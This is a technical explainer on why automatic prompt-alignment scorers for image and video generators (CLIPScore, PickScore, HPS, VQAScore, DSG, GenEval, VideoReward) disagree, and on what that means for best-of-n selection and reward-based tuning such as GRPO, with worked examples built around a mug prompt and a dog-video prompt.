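# Why automatic prompt-alignment metrics for image and video generators disagree, and what follows for reward-based tuning

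## Prompt alignment, learned scorers and reward-based tuning

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator produces a picture or a clip from a written prompt. Prompt alignment is the degree to which the output shows what the prompt asks for, apart from how good it looks. People can judge this, but their time is expensive. *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report from Google, describes collecting 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people to compare six image generators. Developers therefore rely on scorers, which are learned models that take a prompt and an output and return a number. They often use the same number as a reward, which they try to raise when they train a generator further. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on such rewards as a standard stage of training for diffusion models, the family that includes most current image and video generators.

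Two prompts serve as examples throughout. The image prompt, "a red mug to the left of a blue book", specifies two objects, two colours and one spatial relation. The video prompt, "a dog drops a ball and then sits down", specifies two actions and their order, which no single frame can show.

### Alignment, quality and preference

A score may reflect visual quality or overall human preference as well as prompt alignment. Visual quality is how good the output looks to someone who hasn't read the prompt. Overall preference is which of two outputs a person would rather have, given the prompt and everything else about the outputs.

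An image or video can have high visual quality but poor prompt alignment, or the reverse. If a prompt asks for a red mug to the left of a blue book, a softly lit, magazine-grade photograph with the mug on the right has high quality but gets one relation wrong. Another image might put the mug on the left but smear its handle into the table, making it aligned but ugly. Which of the two a person prefers depends on what the picture is for. Similarly, if the prompt asks for a dog to drop a ball and then sit, a clip in which the dog sits first can have flawless fur, fluid motion, every object and both actions, but it is misaligned because the actions are in the wrong order.

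Google's team asked raters separate questions about overall preference, alignment and visual appeal. For overall preference, raters saw the prompt with two images and chose the one they would rather get from an image generator. For alignment, they chose the image that "better captures the intent of the prompt" and were told to ignore defects. For visual appeal, they did not see the prompt. Imagen 3 led on alignment and overall preference, while a rival generator, Midjourney v6, led on appeal.

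Several datasets for training scorers make a similar split. Annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) gave separate marks from 1 to 7 for the overall result, the match between image and text, and fidelity, where a unicorn with several horns loses points. *HPSv3++* (2026) labels text-following and aesthetic quality separately and describes the two as "often conflicting". Because video adds movement, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) had annotators judge visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately.

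Annotation schemes differ, though, on whether physical plausibility belongs to alignment or quality. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, asks annotators to judge faithfulness to the prompt, "not visual polish", and to put the core action and its physics ahead of characters and background. The aesthetic label in *HPSv3++*, by contrast, includes physical commonsense. If the dog's ball floats upwards when the dog lets go, that is an alignment fault under the first scheme and a quality fault under the second. Some disagreement between scorers may therefore begin with the labels, before any training.

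Some aspects of alignment may count more towards preference than others. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open models on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. The attributes that did correlate included compositional correctness, which covered the direction and location of objects. This suggests that misplacing an object might lower preference more than omitting it, a surprising result and a reason not to rely too heavily on one set of raters.

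*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) argues, by contrast, that human judgements are closely tied to alignment. Its examples are pairs of high-quality images in which annotators chose the more faithful one, such as a picture with the two portals that the prompt asked for over a picture with one. Its quantitative evidence is a correlation with the outputs of preference scorers, which only approximate human judgements. The two findings are compatible, because annotators choose mostly by fidelity to the prompt when both images look equally good, but appearance also affects their choice when one looks better.

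### From a picture to a number

Scorers reach their number by different routes, and a few terms recur in all of them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, arranged so that inputs with related content get similar lists. If one network embeds the prompt as a vector $u$ and another embeds the image as a vector $v$ of the same length, their cosine similarity is

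$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. CLIPScore, an early and still common similarity scorer, works this way, so it represents the whole prompt, including colours and spatial relations such as "to the left of", as a single direction.

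A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. A developer can show it the picture, ask whether a red mug stands to the left of a blue book, and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

Other scorers learn from people's choices. Their raw material is the preference pair: one prompt $c$, an output $x_w$ that a person preferred and an output $x_l$ that the person rejected. To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it for image generators as

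$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the scorer. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))$ over all pairs. A pair that the scorer has the right way round by 2 points adds about 0.13 to the loss. The same pair the wrong way round adds about 2.13.

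The formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing. A 7 for the mug picture and a 5 for the dog picture therefore need not mean that the mug picture is a better response to its prompt than the dog picture is to its own.

The loss also records only which output won, not why. If the winning mug picture has both the right layout and the nicer light, a scorer can fit the choice by responding to light alone. Su and colleagues criticise conventional preference data for this reason, because the two images tend to differ in style, artefacts and correctness all at once.

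### Four uses of a score

Reporting is the mildest use of a scorer, because an error makes the published comparison wrong but doesn't change the generators. A developer generates outputs for a fixed list of prompts, averages their scores and publishes the average beside those of rival generators. *Imagen 3* includes such a comparison on four prompt sets, using VQAScore, which is based on a vision-language model's answer to a yes-or-no question.

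Best-of-n selection puts the score to work. The generator produces $n$ candidates for one prompt, and the developer keeps

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x_i\in\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} r(x_i,c).$$

Selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged and requires $n$ generations for each picture delivered. It can only choose among images the generator produces, so if none of sixteen candidates has the mug on the left, the selected image will not either. If five of them do but the scorer does not distinguish left from right, some other feature, perhaps the mug's glaze, will determine which image is selected.

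Reward-based tuning changes the generator itself. One way to do this is to send gradients through the scorer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. Each step is differentiable, and so are most scorers, so it is possible to calculate how to adjust each of the generator's weights to raise the final score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that following the gradient through only the last of the 50 steps gave the best reward for the computation spent. On a scorer of aesthetic quality, their approach was more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning they compared it with.

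Reinforcement learning needs only the number, not its gradient, so the reward can come from anything that returns one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used an object detector for prompts that specify a count. If the prompt asks for four mugs and the detector finds three, the reward is 1 - 1/4, or 0.75. The usual objective for such tuning is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D},\,x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

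Here $p_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original and $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts. The expected reward favours high scores, and the KL penalty discourages the generator from moving away from the original. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over outputs $x$ drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two generators behave identically, and it grows as the tuned one favours outputs that the original would rarely have made. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

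For each prompt, a generator that reached the exact maximum would satisfy

$$p^{*}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

So if one picture scores higher than another by $\beta$, tuning multiplies its relative odds by $e$, about 2.7. If two pictures get the same score, their relative odds don't change. If a scorer gives the same score whether a mug is on the left or the right, tuning won't push the generator to move the mug, however long the run. And if a scorer slightly favors warm light, tuning with a small enough $\beta$ will make warm light dominate the output.

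Practical algorithms approach that maximum by trial and comparison. The most common at present is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For one prompt it generates a group of $G$ outputs, scores each and computes an advantage for the $i$-th:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Suppose four mug pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation conveniently makes the scorer's units irrelevant, but it also turns tiny differences between scores into a full-strength training signal,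 even when those differences are noise.

The comparison needs variety within the group, but many current generators follow a fixed path once they have their starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore added randomness at each step to let the method explore. GRPO also has to spread one final score over all the steps that led to it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, describe this as especially hard for video, because it is hard to tell from a single score for the clip which part of the process put the sitting before the dropping. Work on such problems has grown quickly, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025.

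Lin and colleagues found in experiments on fast image and video generators that gradient methods worked best when the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute. For other cases, they recommend reinforcement learning methods that compare outputs within a group.

### Agreement, accuracy and reward hacking

Scorers use different scales, so their raw scores can't be meaningfully compared. Rank correlation instead compares how they order the same items. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through values near 0 for unrelated orders, to -1 for exactly reversed orders. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two scorers order alike minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. If one scorer orders four mug pictures A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, C, D, they agree on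 five of the six pairs. Tau is then (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67, while rho is 0.8, so a tau value can't be compared directly with a rho value.

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which a scorer gives the higher score to the item favoured by the reference label, which is usually a human choice. Random guessing yields 50%. Ties need a rule, and *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* reports accuracy both with and without them. Accuracy also depends on the pairs as much as on the scorer. HPSv3, a scorer trained on human preferences, reaches about 77% on its own dataset's test pairs, according to the comparison in *HPSv3++*, but 66.8% on ImageReward's pairs in tests by Su and colleagues.

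Even human reference labels may have been filtered by models. *HPSv3++* discarded a pair whenever a vision-language model and HPSv3 both contradicted the annotator. This removes annotation mistakes, but it probably also removes some pairs where the annotator was right and both models were wrong, which are the pairs most needed for testing scorers.

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but what the developer wanted it to measure does not improve, or gets worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) define it through the gap between an imperfect proxy and the true objective. They found that tuning on a preference-trained scorer raised its score while compositional correctness fell. In the Flow-GRPO work, Liu and colleagues instead describe the loss as one of image quality or diversity. Whether a given run counts as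 hacking depends on the developer's aim. If tuning produces increasingly attractive photographs with the mug on the wrong side, it has failed a developer who wanted alignment but may satisfy one who wanted pictures that people like. The usual precaution is to check the tuned generator with a held-out scorer, meaning one that was not used in tuning.

Suppose two scorers rank a generator's pictures of mugs differently, and a developer tunes the generator on one scorer until its average score rises while the other's stays flat. The generator may now put mugs on the left more often, as prompted, and the second scorer may not respond to left and right. Or the generator may have found a kind of lighting that raises the first score but has nothing to do with the mug's position. The first score rises in both cases, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the generator follows the prompt better.

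## What each kind of scorer computes

A scorer can penalise a mug on the wrong side only if every step from input to score preserves the mug's position. Families of scorers differ in those steps and in the labels they were trained on. Researchers in 2026 still report older scorers such as CLIPScore (2021), PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward (all 2023), and VQAScore (2024) alongside HPSv3 and VideoReward (both 2025), which build on vision-language models.

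### Similarity scorers

CLIPScore began as a way to grade captions for photographs. Earlier metrics compared a machine-written caption with captions that people had written. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, compared it with the photograph itself. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that had learned from 400 million images and captions on the web. With $c$ for the text embedding and $v$ for the image embedding, the score is

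$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\,\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big).$$

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiply by 2.5 to stretch the scores over roughly 0 to 1. Other papers multiply by 100, so a cosine of 0.30 appears as 30 instead of 0.75. People who evaluate generators also reverse the original task by keeping the text fixed and varying the image.

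To score the mug picture, CLIP's image network takes a version shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and computes a single list of 512 numbers. The text network computes another 512 numbers from "A photo depicts a red mug to the left of a blue book". (Hessel and colleagues found that adding the first three words helped slightly.) The two networks run separately until the final cosine, so the prompt doesn't affect which features of the picture end up in the image's 512 numbers.

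CLIP's training gave the networks little reason to keep the mug's position. For each image in a batch, training raises the similarity to its own caption and lowers the similarity to everyone else's:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v_i,c_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. If the other captions in the batch are about horses, bridges and birthday cakes, "mug" and "book" are enough to pick out the right one. Few batches would happen to contain the same caption with left and right exchanged. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

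CLIP's text network also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and CLIPScore discards the rest of the prompt. Both running prompts fit easily, but modern prompts often don't. Some of the prompts used in *JoLT* (2026), a method for generating very large images, exceeded the limit. Its images were up to 4,096 pixels on a side, and shrinking the largest to 224 leaves one pixel for every 334 in the original.

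For video, the usual shortcut is to score $T$ frames separately and take the mean:

$$s(c,\text{clip})=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(c,v_t).$$

Three papers report a CLIP score for video, but their numbers aren't comparable because they compute it differently. *Prompt2Effect* (2026), on adding visual effects to video, samples 16 frames. *CultureScore* (2026), on cultural accuracy, uses a larger CLIP model and a single frame two seconds into the clip. *RoboWorM* (2026), which evaluates simulated robot footage, averages over frames but scores only the clause that states the robot's task, because a description of the camera layout could push that clause past CLIP's 77-token limit.

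Because a mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the dog clip gets the same score when played backwards. Averaging also dilutes brief events. Suppose an ordinary frame of the dog has a cosine of 0.28 with the prompt, and a frame of the ball leaving its mouth has 0.34. If two of 16 frames catch the drop, the clip scores 0.2875, against 0.28 for a clip in which the dog never drops the ball. A change of lighting could easily shift the score by more than that. *Prompt2Effect* counts averaging's penalty on momentary effects as an advantage. That makes sense for effects meant to last, but not for a dropped ball, which is supposed to be momentary.

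Video encoders process several frames together and return one embedding for the clip, so they could in principle capture the order of events. *Gameplay Highlights Generation* (2025) describes X-CLIP as taking 32 frames at 224 pixels. *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (2022) pretrained it on Kinetics-400, a set of clips each labeled with one of 400 actions. X-CLIP therefore learned to match a clip with the name of an action, which is very different from matching it with a sentence about two actions in sequence.

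ViCLIP learned from InternVid, a collection of 234 million web clips with automatically generated captions, according to *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026). If the captioning software left out the order of events, ViCLIP could not learn it from the text. In *UEC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, ViCLIP takes eight frames and at most 32 text tokens. The benchmark's prompts were longer, so *UEC-Bench* split them into sentence-sized pieces and averaged the pieces' cosine similarities to the video. This keeps all the words, but it separates "the dog drops a ball" from "then it sits down", and neither piece alone specifies the order of the two events.

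*VideoCLIP-XL* (2024) extended this kind of encoder to long descriptions. Similarity scorers are still in use. For example, *Meta Inverse Prompting for Video Generative Models* (October 2026) measures alignment with ViCLIP and with SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP.

### Preference-trained scorers for images

PickScore and HPSv2 happen to be similar enough for a nearly controlled comparison, and their largest difference is in the training labels. Both start from the same size of open-source CLIP model, ViT-H/14, which takes 224-pixel images and 77 tokens of text. Both teams trained it for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and nearly the same learning rate. Each score is still the similarity between a text embedding and an image embedding, multiplied by a constant, and training fits it to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.

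PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), was trained on choices people made in a free web app. A user typed a prompt, received two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Users had no guidelines and judged by whatever they had in mind when they wrote the prompt. The training set held 583,747 judgements by 4,375 people, on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. A tie counts as a half-and-half preference, so for a tied pair the loss is lowest when both images score the same. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a better-looking image than unmodified CLIP did, though sometimes one that was less faithful to the prompt.

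HPSv2, introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), was trained on rankings by paid annotators who followed written rules. The team first used ChatGPT to remove style words, such as artists' names, from most of the prompts. Annotators then ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 training comparisons. The images came from CogView2, DALL·E 2, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, along with some real photographs.

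The annotators' guidelines put image quality ahead of alignment. A more attractive, better-made image "should take precedence" even when the other fits the prompt better. Annotators were to rely on alignment when two images were about equally appealing. In one example, for a cat with two horns, the preferred picture has elf ears where the horns should be, but the alternative is blurry and malformed. By the same rule, annotators should prefer the attractive photograph with the mug on the right to the picture with the mug on the left and a smeared handle.

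*ImageReward* builds on BLIP, a model that combines image and text features through cross-attention. When BLIP processes the word "red", it can draw on particular regions of the image, whereas CLIP has only a summary of the whole. A small network then turns BLIP's output into a score. The training pairs are part of a set of 136,892, drawn from prompts with four to nine images each. All the images come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion outputs. The released code cuts prompts at 35 tokens, less than half of CLIP's limit.

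Its annotation guidelines usually rank fidelity and harmlessness above alignment, but an image that clearly matches the text better should win if its other faults are slight. An annotator who considered the smeared handle a slight fault would therefore choose the picture with the mug on the left. HPSv2's guidelines favor the other picture, so two scorers that each learned their own guidelines perfectly would disagree.

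HPSv3 replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, raised the image size to 448 pixels and retrained the entire model. They also changed what it predicts. Instead of a single score, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image, and the probability that one image wins is the average of the Bradley-Terry formula over both distributions:

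$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\iint \sigma_{\mathrm{s}}(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{s}}$ is the sigmoid function. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, a lead of 2 points means about a 73% chance of winning instead of 88%. The model can therefore give a hard pair a probability closer to 50%, and a mistaken label does less damage in training.

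HPSv3 had annotators weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match with the prompt, and warned them "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Between nine and 19 people judged each pair, and HPSv3 used only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the winner for training. This filter removes noise, but it probably also removes many pairs in which one image looks better and the other follows the prompt better, because people disagree about them.

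About 47% of HPSv3's training data comes from the datasets used to train the scorers it is meant to replace. Of about 1.52 million pairs, 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPSv2's dataset and 120,000 from ImageReward's. The rest came from Midjourney users' choices and from new comparisons, which included real photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3. Because of this overlap, when HPSv3 and PickScore both rate an image highly, their scores are only partly independent evidence that it is good.

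Comparing PickScore with HPSv2 only roughly isolates the effect of training data. Ma, Shui and colleagues tested that effect directly by training HPSv3's architecture separately on three older datasets, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's and HPSv2's, and testing each version on all three. Each version beat the other two on test pairs from its own dataset. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic reached 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's pairs, against 64.4% for both others, but came last on ImageReward's and HPSv2's. Since the architecture was the same throughout, differences in the labels and images were enough to produce scorers with different preferences.

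Researchers disagree on whether PickScore measures text alignment or image quality, as two papers from June 2026 show. *NoiseTilt* (2026), a method for steering generators towards a reward, uses PickScore as the reward for text alignment and checks image quality with ImageReward and HPSv2. *Disco-LoRA* (2026), on customised video, averages PickScore over frames and lists it under perceptual quality. The annotation rules support the second reading more, but both are partly right because all of these scorers mix alignment and quality in proportions that nobody set explicitly.

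### Preference-trained scorers for video

VideoScore (2024) was trained on human ratings of about 37,600 clips from 11 generators. It gives five scores, which *CultureScore* lists as visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree (how much moves), text-to-video alignment and factual consistency. Because people rated each clip on its own instead of choosing between two, these scores can in principle be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. VideoScore2 (2025) scores only visual quality, text alignment and physical or common-sense consistency, and writes a rationale before giving the scores. If the dog's ball floats upwards, the fault belongs under consistency in both versions, so the alignment score can stay high.

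*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced VideoReward, also distributed as VideoAlign. The scorer builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller version of the model used in HPSv3, and was trained on about 182,000 comparisons of clips from 12 generators. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The model processes its input from left to right and computes visual and motion quality at positions after the video but before the prompt, so those two scores cannot depend on the prompt.

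A user who wants alignment can therefore take the third output by itself, but many add up all three. *NoiseTilt* reports a single VideoReward figure, which its method raises from -0.399 to 3.465, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the only output that depends on the prompt. Under text alignment, its table of held-out measures lists subject and background consistency from VBench, a widely used suite of video metrics. Both compare a clip's frames with one another without using the prompt.

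### Question-answering scorers

Question-answering scorers need no preference labels. They reuse a model that already answers questions about pictures, so the model processes the prompt and the picture together.

VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "Yes" to a single question. For the mug prompt, the question is 'Does this figure show "a red mug to the left of a blue book"? Please answer yes or no.' Lin, Pathak and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered. In LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model at the time, the image comes before the question and information flows only forwards, so the question can't alter how the model represents the image. They trained a replacement, CLIP-FlanT5, in which image and question influence each other. For video they averaged the score over frames, which brings back the problem that a clip and its reversal get the same score.

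TIFA, an earlier scorer, splits the prompt up. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had GPT-3 list the elements of a prompt and write two questions for each. One has the answer "yes" if the image is faithful, and the other has the element itself as its answer. For "to the left of", these might be "Is the mug to the left of the book?" and "Is the mug to the left or to the right of the book?" A second language model then answers every question from the text alone, and questions on which it disagrees with GPT-3 drop out. A vision-language model answers the rest from the picture. The score is the share it gets right:

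$$\text{TIFA}(x,c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer from picture}_i=\text{expected answer}_i\big].$$

The mug prompt has five elements (mug, red, book, blue and the relation), so it yields ten questions, two per element, if none are discarded. A picture that is right except for the mug's position should score 8/10.

Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) asks one yes-or-no question per element of the prompt and records which questions depend on others. "Is the book blue?" depends on "Is there a book?", and the question about the relation depends on both objects being present. When the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. Suppose the picture shows a red mug on a blue tablecloth and no book. Without dependencies, a model might still wrongly answer "yes" to "Is the book blue?" because the tablecloth is blue. With them, DSG gives 2/5. The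 rule can only lower a score. *JoLT* reports DSG with and without dependencies for four generation methods, and the rule lowered the average scores by 0.05 to 0.07.

The score in this approach depends entirely on the questions. Lin, Pathak and colleagues cite a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, for which DSG produced the question "is the someone happy?" Similarly, if the language model's questions for the dog prompt cover whether the dog drops a ball and whether it sits, but not which happens first, a clip in the wrong order gets full marks.

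The original question-answering models behind TIFA and VQAScore are now outdated, but both methods still work with newer models answering the questions. *JoLT* ran both DSG and VQAScore on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in April 2026. A VQAScore from 2024 and one from 2026 may therefore have only the question in common, so a paper that reports the score without naming the model leaves out most of the method.

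*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the questions with measurements. It uses the object detector Mask2Former to outline the objects in a picture. To check a position, it compares the centres of the two objects' boxes and requires a minimum distance between them that depends on the boxes' size. To check a colour, it crops the picture to one object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among 11 colour names, which CLIP does better than matching a whole sentence. The final score is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

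Relying on a detector limits GenEval's vocabulary. Its prompts come from templates and name objects from the 80 classes on which the detector trained, which include cups and books but not mugs. One template specifies a position and another specifies two colours, but none does both, so the running example would have to be split into "a photo of a cup to the left of a book" and "a photo of a red cup and a blue book". Ghosh and colleagues also report that the colour check can fail on objects with holes, because the outline may include whatever shows through the hole. A cup's handle might well cause this problem.

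These scorers can disagree even when they all identify everything in the pictures correctly. Suppose one generator always draws the right objects in the right colours but puts the mug on the wrong side. A second draws a perfect picture half the time and an empty table otherwise. DSG gives the first generator 0.8 and the second 0.5. A GenEval-style rule that requires every element to be correct would give the first 0 and the second 0.5, reversing the ranking. A developer has to decide which generator follows prompts better before either score is of much use.

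### Inputs, training targets and where to expect disagreement

The table lists each scorer's limits. "Long" means that the prompt goes to a language model that accepts far more than 77 tokens.

| Scorer | Picture or clip | Prompt | Learned to predict | Question its number answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (2021) | One image or frame, 224 px | 77 tokens | Which caption belongs to which image | Does the picture resemble images that come with such text? |
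| X-CLIP (2022) | 32 frames, 224 px | Action names in training | The action in a clip | Which action does the clip resemble? |
| ViCLIP (2023) | 8 frames | 32 tokens | Which caption belongs to which clip | Does the clip resemble clips that come with such text? |
| VideoCLIP-XL (2024) | Several frames | Long descriptions | Which description belongs to which clip | The same, for longer text |
| PickScore (2023) | One image, 224 px | 77 tokens | App users' choices for their own prompts | Would the person who wrote the prompt pick this? |
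| HPSv2 (2023) | One image, 224 px | 77 tokens | Rankings with quality first | Would annotators rank this higher, mostly on looks? |
| ImageReward (2023) | One image, 224 px | 35 tokens | Rankings with fidelity and harmlessness usually first | Would annotators rank this higher, mostly on soundness? |
| HPSv3 (2025) | One image, 448 px | Long | Near-unanimous choices on looks, detail and match | Would most people clearly prefer this? |
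| VideoScore (2024), VideoScore2 (2025) | Several frames | Long | Ratings on five or three aspects | What mark would a rater give on each aspect? |
| VideoReward (2025) | Several frames | Long, for one of three outputs | Choices on visual quality, motion and alignment | Which clip is better on each aspect? |
| VQAScore (2024) | Image or single frames; size depends on the model | Long | Answers to questions about pictures | How likely is "yes" for the whole prompt? |
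| TIFA (2023), DSG (2023) | Image; size depends on the model | Long, split into questions | Answers to questions about pictures | What share of the elements is there? |
| GenEval (2023) | One image | Fixed templates | Outlines and classes of objects | Is every element right? |

The table's column of training targets is probably the best guide to where scorers will disagree. When one picture is both more attractive and more faithful to the prompt than another, nearly every scorer in the table should score it higher. When the more faithful picture is uglier, HPSv2 should tend to score the more attractive picture higher, DSG should score the faithful one higher, and ImageReward's ranking should depend on how bad the flaws are. Two scorers can therefore agree on most pairs from a weak generator, whose failures tend to be ugly as well as wrong, but disagree on pairs from a strong one, whose failures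 look good.

CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 cut off long prompts. If a prompt spends 80 tokens on the kitchen before it mentions where the mug stands, these scorers receive no text about the mug's position, and better training could not make up for that. VQAScore receives the whole prompt. Scorers can also lose small objects and fine texture when they shrink an image. *JoLT* does not base its conclusions on HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2), ImageReward or PickScore, partly because all three shrink images to 224 pixels.

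Scorers are more likely to agree when they share a model or data. PickScore and HPSv2 are built on the same CLIP model, HPSv3 reuses their data, and any two question-answering scorers that run on the same vision-language model share its weaknesses. *JoLT* found strong correlations only between variants of the same scorer. Agreement between related scorers is weak evidence that either is right, because if their shared model can't tell left from right, both will make the same mistake.

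## Measuring how far the scorers disagree

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used two vision-language models to rate the physical plausibility of the same generated videos. The rank correlation between the two models' ratings was only 0.26 for individual videos, but 0.82 after averaging the ratings for each generator. The models largely disagree about individual videos but mostly agree about which generators produce physically plausible ones. The correlation that matters to a developer depends on how they will use the scores.

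### Single images, prompts and generators

The simplest method pools all the images and computes one correlation between two scorers. Differences in prompt difficulty can make that correlation too high. Suppose the red-mug prompt is easy, a prompt for nine mugs in a row is hard, and a generator makes two pictures for each. Scorer A gives the easy pair 0.9 and 0.8 and the hard pair 0.3 and 0.2. Scorer B gives them 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.2 and 0.3. Spearman's rho over the four pictures is 0.6 because both scorers give the easy prompt higher marks, even though they disagree about which picture is better for each prompt.

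Centring removes the effect of difficulty. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $j$ for prompt $i$, and each prompt has $m$ images, the centred score is

$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}s_{ik}.$$

In the example, the correlation after centring is -1. Another option is to compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results. This is the main measure in *VideoArgus* (2026), a benchmark that compares six video generators on each input. Averaging gives every prompt equal weight, whereas the correlation after centring gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores.

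Best-of-n and GRPO compare only outputs for the same prompt, so a developer who plans to use either needs to know how well scorers agree within prompts. For a leaderboard, which ranks generators by average score, the developer needs to compare the two scorers' final rankings.

Centring scores by prompt does not remove the influence of the generator. If one generator is much better than the rest, two scorers can agree simply because both favour its outputs. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used only the generators' names to predict which of two videos people had preferred, and were right for 74% to 78% of pairs across three video benchmarks. VideoReward, which uses the videos themselves, was less accurate on all three. Visual quality may have a similar effect. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025) found that scores for different aspects of long videos tend to rise together, and relates this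 to better-looking videos generally scoring higher.

Training data can also bias a scorer toward particular generators. VideoReward scored CogVideo, a generator in its training data, higher in 41% of comparisons on a newer benchmark, while people preferred it in 28%. For Sora, which was not in that data, the figures were 48% and 62%. Li and colleagues point out that the pattern covers only four generators and would arise by chance one time in eight. If the bias is real, two scorers trained on the same comparisons could share it and agree for that reason. Correlating scores separately within each generator's outputs avoids this problem, but prompt difficulty then affects the correlation again, so a careful analysis would centre scores by both generator and prompt.

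A low correlation over single images doesn't necessarily mean that two scorers measure different things. Each also makes errors of its own, such as mistaking a jug for a mug. Suppose a share $R$ of a scorer's variance reflects what it measures and the rest is independent error. The ordinary correlation between two scorers is then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

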